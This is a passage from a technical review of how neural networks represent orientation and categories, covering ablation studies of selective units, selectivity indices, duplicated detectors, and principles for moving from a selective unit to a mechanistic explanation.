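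A transformer may have little need for features that combine orientation and position. In the 1986 account of the binding problem, separate units for orientation and place could not show which line was where. A vision transformer has a separate token for each patch, and every token can contain the same features. If the "vertical" feature is active in a token on the left and the "horizontal" feature in a token on the right, the two lines are represented separately. Later layers can get each patch's location from a position feature in the same token. The network can thus represent a vertical line at a particular place without a unit, or even a single autoencoder feature, for that combination.

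## What removing selective units shows

Researchers identified most of the oriented detectors described so far from their weights or responses, which doesn't show that the rest of the network depends on them. Sejnowski and Lehky, for example, used the connections of the shading network's units to work out what they did, but did not confirm it by removing each type. The best-known removal experiments concern units that prefer one category of object, and their results seem to count against the importance of selective units in general.

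### Selectivity for categories

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied a fully connected network trained on MNIST and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They calculated each unit's average activity for every category of test image, and from these averages a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

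Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for its best category and μ_rest is its average activity over all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every category and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. In the convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues treated each channel as one unit.

Morcos and colleagues removed a unit by fixing its activity at zero for every image, then measured how much the network's error increased. If selective units matter most, removing units with a higher selectivity index should increase the error more. In the MNIST network, the correlation between the index and the increase in error was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing a selective channel tended to do less harm than removing an unselective one. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded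 that highly selective units might harm performance, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading.

Morcos and colleagues also pointed out that they had not examined selectivity for features such as orientation, which can differ greatly from selectivity for categories. Suppose a channel responds only to vertical edges, and its average activity is 1.2 for trucks and 1.0 for every other category. Its orientation selectivity index is 1, but its category selectivity index is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, so they would have counted it as unselective.

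Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 networks came from the early layers, where oriented detectors usually appear. The channels whose removal did the most damage may therefore have included edge detectors that help with every category. This can't be confirmed without tuning curves for those channels, but the possibility means that the result can't be used as evidence against oriented detectors.

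### Removing or boosting orientation-tuned units

Few researchers have used orientation tuning to choose which units to remove. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe one such study, by Ukita (2018), on convolutional image classifiers. Removing units with high orientation selectivity reduced accuracy more than removing units with low selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos do not report the size of this effect.

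Strongly tuned units might also differ from the others in ways unrelated to orientation. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from four convolutional networks and found that selectivity predicted the damage better when combined with the units' average activity. A fair test of orientation tuning would therefore compare tuned and untuned units that are equally active.

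Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system*, changed the activity of tuned units without removing them. They replaced the final layer of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet with a classifier for each of nine orientations, which reported whether that orientation was present. Each test image contained two gratings that differed in colour and orientation. The vertical classifier was correct 92 per cent of the time, which Lindsay and Miller attribute to the many vertical lines in the training photographs. They left it out of the rest of the analysis. The other classifiers averaged 60.25 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

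Lindsay and Miller then multiplied the activity of each channel in one layer by

1 + β × (the channel's tuning value for the orientation in question),

where β sets the strength of the change. The tuning value is positive if the channel responds more than usual to that orientation and negative if it responds less. At the best strength, this raised accuracy by up to 14.4 percentage points, with the largest gain at the tenth of the 13 convolutional layers. Orientation-tuned channels in that layer can therefore influence the network's answers about orientation.

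In the early layers, however, a channel's tuning was a poor guide to its influence. Lindsay and Miller calculated how a small increase in each channel's activity would affect the network's answer, and compared this with the channel's tuning. The correlation was negative in these layers, so boosting channels that preferred an orientation tended to make the network less likely to report it. On a different task, in which the network had to name the colour of the grating with a given orientation, tuning and influence agreed best in the lower layers instead.

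Other experiments have removed units tuned to different simple properties. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports removing first-layer units according to their tuning for colour and for fine or coarse detail. A network trained in the ordinary way and one whose training imitated early visual development depended to different extents on units with low colour sensitivity or a preference for coarse detail. How much a unit matters can also depend on the test images. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) simulates lesions in a model of the simple cells in the visual cortex. The two channels for the coarsest detail could classify objects effectively on a plain grey background, but they became less useful as the images became more varied.

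### Two copies of one detector

Removing one unit can seem harmless even when the network depends completely on what that unit detects. Suppose a network contains two copies, A and B, of the vertical-line filter from the worked example, each with a ReLU and a bias of −4. Each copy outputs 2 for a vertical line in the right place and 0 for a horizontal line. An output unit adds the two responses and outputs "vertical" if the total is above a threshold. Half the test images show a vertical line and half show a horizontal line.

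| Units removed | Total for a vertical line | Accuracy, threshold 1 | Accuracy, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| A | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| A and B | 0 | 50% | 50% |

If the threshold is 1, an experimenter who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither A nor B mattered, but removing both makes the network miss every vertical line. If the threshold is 3, each unit seems essential, although its weights and responses have not changed. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the later units as well as the unit removed.

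One remedy is to remove units one after another and average the loss each unit causes over different orders. With a threshold of 1, removing the first of A and B causes no loss, and removing the second causes a loss of 50 points. Each unit therefore averages 25 points, which correctly divides the credit between them. A useless third unit would average 0. Large networks require much more computation because the number of possible orders grows very quickly.

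Some training methods encourage networks to duplicate detectors. If dropout switches off 30 per cent of units at random, a detector with a single copy is missing 30 per cent of the time, one with two copies 9 per cent and one with three 2.7 per cent. Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout favours just enough copies to withstand the rate used in training. In their experiments, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of removed units passed that rate. Beyond it, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

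*Understanding the Importance of Single Directions* (2018) reports that many other units in the same layer can make up for what a removed unit represented. They don't have to be exact copies of it. Neighbouring units in a coarse code could also compensate for its loss.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar case in mice. Before a delayed movement, activity in an area on each side of the brain predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the pattern of activity was disturbed but soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the delay. Silencing only one side would not have revealed that either side could restore the other.

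### Training without selective units

Ablation has another limitation, because it tests a network whose other units developed alongside the missing one. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity of the units).

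A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues had used before, measures selectivity for categories.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent. In another network, trained on small ImageNet photographs, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity harmed every network they tried. When they reduced selectivity in single units, it also declined in combinations of units, so it had not merely moved there.

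These networks therefore didn't need units that are strongly selective for one category. Orientation could be different, since a classifier has to find outlines before it can recognise most objects, and Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita's result as evidence that some types of selectivity matter. To test this, one could replace the category index in their formula with the orientation selectivity index and retrain the same networks. If accuracy stayed high while orientation tuning disappeared, oriented detectors would be a common but unnecessary solution.

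### Damage to particular categories

Average accuracy can also hide a unit's importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the removal experiments but measured accuracy for each category separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene, they removed a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

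The two results are compatible because each category contributes only 1/365 of the average. A 23-point fall in one category lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the overall loss.

The bed unit was not exceptional, since removing any one of more than half the units in its layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one category. Removing even an unimportant unit will seem to do some damage if one looks only at the worst of 365 category changes, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activity, set one coordinate to zero and rotated it back. Removing a unit damaged the worst-affected category more than removing a random direction did, which suggests that the units' own axes matter in this network.

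They also removed several units in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given category. The first five removals lowered accuracy for that category by about 28 per cent on average, and the first ten by more than 40 per cent. Removing random units made almost no difference. Accuracy for a category therefore depends on a small group of units, none of which is indispensable.

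Selective units can interfere with recognizing other categories. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing such units made the network worse at the category they were selective for but better at the rest. This could help explain why Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units had so little effect on overall performance.

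Networks that generate images make it easier to see what a unit contributes. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) matched units to objects by comparing where each unit was active with where each object appeared in the generated picture. It then forced units on or off to see whether the objects appeared or disappeared. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) removed the 20 units most specific to trees from a network that generated pictures of churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings did not change, except that the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

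The damage was large and specific, which is strong evidence that the units help to produce trees in particular. However, the 20 units were tested as a group, and nearly half of the tree area remained. A comparable experiment on lines would be to force a set of vertical detectors on and check whether vertical edges appear in the corresponding places.

### Predicting the brain without selective units

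In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) removed selective units for a different purpose. They searched 35 trained networks for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes. A face unit, for instance, had to respond more to faces than to each other type of image by a strict statistical standard. The trained networks contained such units, but none of 20 untrained networks had qualifying units for all three categories. By contrast, untrained networks contain many units that pass a test for orientation selectivity.

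Dipani and Ratan Murty compared these units with regions of the human brain that prefer the same categories. Across 515 photographs, the region that prefers faces responded almost the same way from person to person, with a median correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise. The best network's agreement with people was 0.32 lower than people's agreement with one another. Different standard sets of test images also picked out very different units in the same network.

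The removal experiment used models trained to predict the brain's responses from a network's activity. Leaving out the selective units had little effect on the predictions, but using only those units made them substantially worse, apparently because the relevant information was spread across the layer.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this study and the one by Morcos and colleagues as showing that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance for a task. But the experiment tested how well the remaining units could predict brain activity, not whether the network still recognised faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested recognition in networks trained without labels and found that removing units selective for different categories caused distinct recognition problems. Both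 results can be true, since a network may need its face units to recognise faces while other units contain enough information to predict brain activity.

### How selective a detector has to be

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures of selectivity. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units in AlexNet. They recorded the responses of more than 5,000 units to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

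One earlier measure, precision, uses only the 60 images that activate a unit most. If 50 of them show lamps, the unit scores 0.83 and counts as a lamp detector. Precision leaves out the unit's weaker responses and the lamps it doesn't respond to, so Gale and colleagues also calculated *informedness*. This is the share of a category's images that activate the unit above a threshold, minus the share of all other images that do. They chose the category and threshold that gave the highest value.

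As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 categories with 700 images each, and a unit's activity is either 1 or 0.

| Lamps that activate the unit | Other images that activate it | Index used by Morcos and colleagues | Informedness | Share of activating images that show lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.79 | 7% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

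The index used by Morcos and colleagues depends only on the ratio between the averages, so it has the same value for both units, although the second misses 92 per cent of the lamps. Even the first unit usually responds to something other than a lamp, because it responds to 560 lamps and to one per cent of the other images, which is 6,993 images.

Gale and colleagues found this problem in the real network. Its most selective units missed many images of their preferred category, responded to many images of other categories, or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) that earlier researchers had described as object detectors. One method had given that label to any unit if the overlap between its active area and the object was more than 4 per cent of their combined area.

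This is consistent with the results for the bed unit. The network can still need a unit that responds to beds and many other things in order to recognise a bedroom, with other units ruling out the alternatives. Ablation measures how much the unit contributes, while informedness measures how well it would work as a detector by itself. Le and Kayal's test of edges against random noise also measured units as detectors by themselves, and first-layer units did poorly on it too.

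### Whether networks learn local codes

Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, has long argued that local codes deserve more attention. In 2009 he cited the highly selective neurons found in animals and people as evidence for such codes in the brain. David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that he had taken too narrow a view of distributed representations, which can include units with highly selective responses. They also thought his account had a more basic difficulty in specifying what a single unit stands for. The worked filter, for example, responds to a vertical line with 6 and to a vertical edge with 3, and these responses alone aren't enough to determine whether it stands for the line, for either pattern or for something else.

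Gale and colleagues summarise later work in which Bowers and colleagues looked for local codes in networks they had trained themselves. The networks were recurrent, meaning that their activity at one moment affects their activity at the next, and modelled human short-term memory for words. When a network had to recall a series of words, many hidden units became perfectly selective for a letter or a word. For example, one unit was more active for every word containing *j* than for any word without it. No such units appeared when a network learned letters or words one at a time.

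Bowers and colleagues attribute this to what they call the superposition catastrophe. If each word is a pattern over many units, the patterns of several words can blend into one that fits other words equally well, as happened with pairs of features in the four-unit layer described earlier. Using one unit for each word avoids this ambiguity. If the explanation is right, networks should learn local codes when they have to represent several things at once, and distributed codes when they represent one thing at a time.

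Földiák's experiments with bars and characters fit this prediction, but they can't distinguish Bowers's explanation from the others, because the two sets of images differed in other ways besides how many things were shown at once.

Finding a perfectly selective unit only partly answers Plaut and McClelland. Bowers's test shows that a unit distinguishes *j* from the other items tested, but another unit might do so equally well, and the first unit might also respond to other items in a larger vocabulary. The test also doesn't show that the network depends on the unit. If two units were perfectly selective for *j*, removing one might not harm recall, as in the example with duplicate line detectors.

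### From a selective unit to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues describe the steps between finding an interesting unit and explaining how a network works. Their six principles, numbered 0 to 5, lead to the following questions about a supposed vertical-line detector.

| Principle | Question about the unit |
|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Would other test images or another index give the same answer? |
| 1. Object of explanation | Is the detector this unit, a group of units or a direction? |
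| 2. Use | Does the network use the unit's information about orientation? |
| 3. Role | Does the unit contribute by detecting a line, or in some other way? |
| 4. Organisation | How does it work together with other units? |
| 5. Invariance | What stays the same in other networks and training runs? |

Researchers do not have to answer the questions in this order, and a later answer may change an earlier one. Much of the evidence on orientation concerns the first two questions. For instance, the decoding results for vision transformers show that deep layers contain information about orientation, but not that the network uses it. The study of curve circuits goes further, because weights set by hand reproduced the responses of the trained curve units.

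Ablation mainly shows whether a network uses a unit. It shows less about the unit's role, because removing a unit also disturbs everything that receives its output. In an example from Hu and colleagues, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a zebra finch's singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The immediate disruption came from the shock to other circuits, not from the loss of something only that region could provide. In artificial networks, later parts can also compensate immediately for a missing one, which makes the missing part's contribution look too small.

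Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a unit's role by predicting what should change, and what should not, when the unit is removed or forced on. If a unit detects vertical lines at the upper left, removing it and any duplicates should cause errors for vertical lines there, but largely spare horizontal lines and lines elsewhere. Later units that detect corners there should become less active. Forcing the unit on should have the opposite effects. A unit that merely keeps the layer's overall activity in a suitable range would not produce this pattern, even if removing it lowered accuracy by the same amount.

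Whether a finding holds across training runs can depend on whether it describes individual units or the whole set. Hu and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders in which individual features changed from one training run to the next, while the space they covered together stayed much the same. Oriented units could behave similarly. One run might produce detectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees and another at 20, 65, 110 and 155. No unit in the first network would have an exact counterpart in the second, but both sets would cover every orientation.
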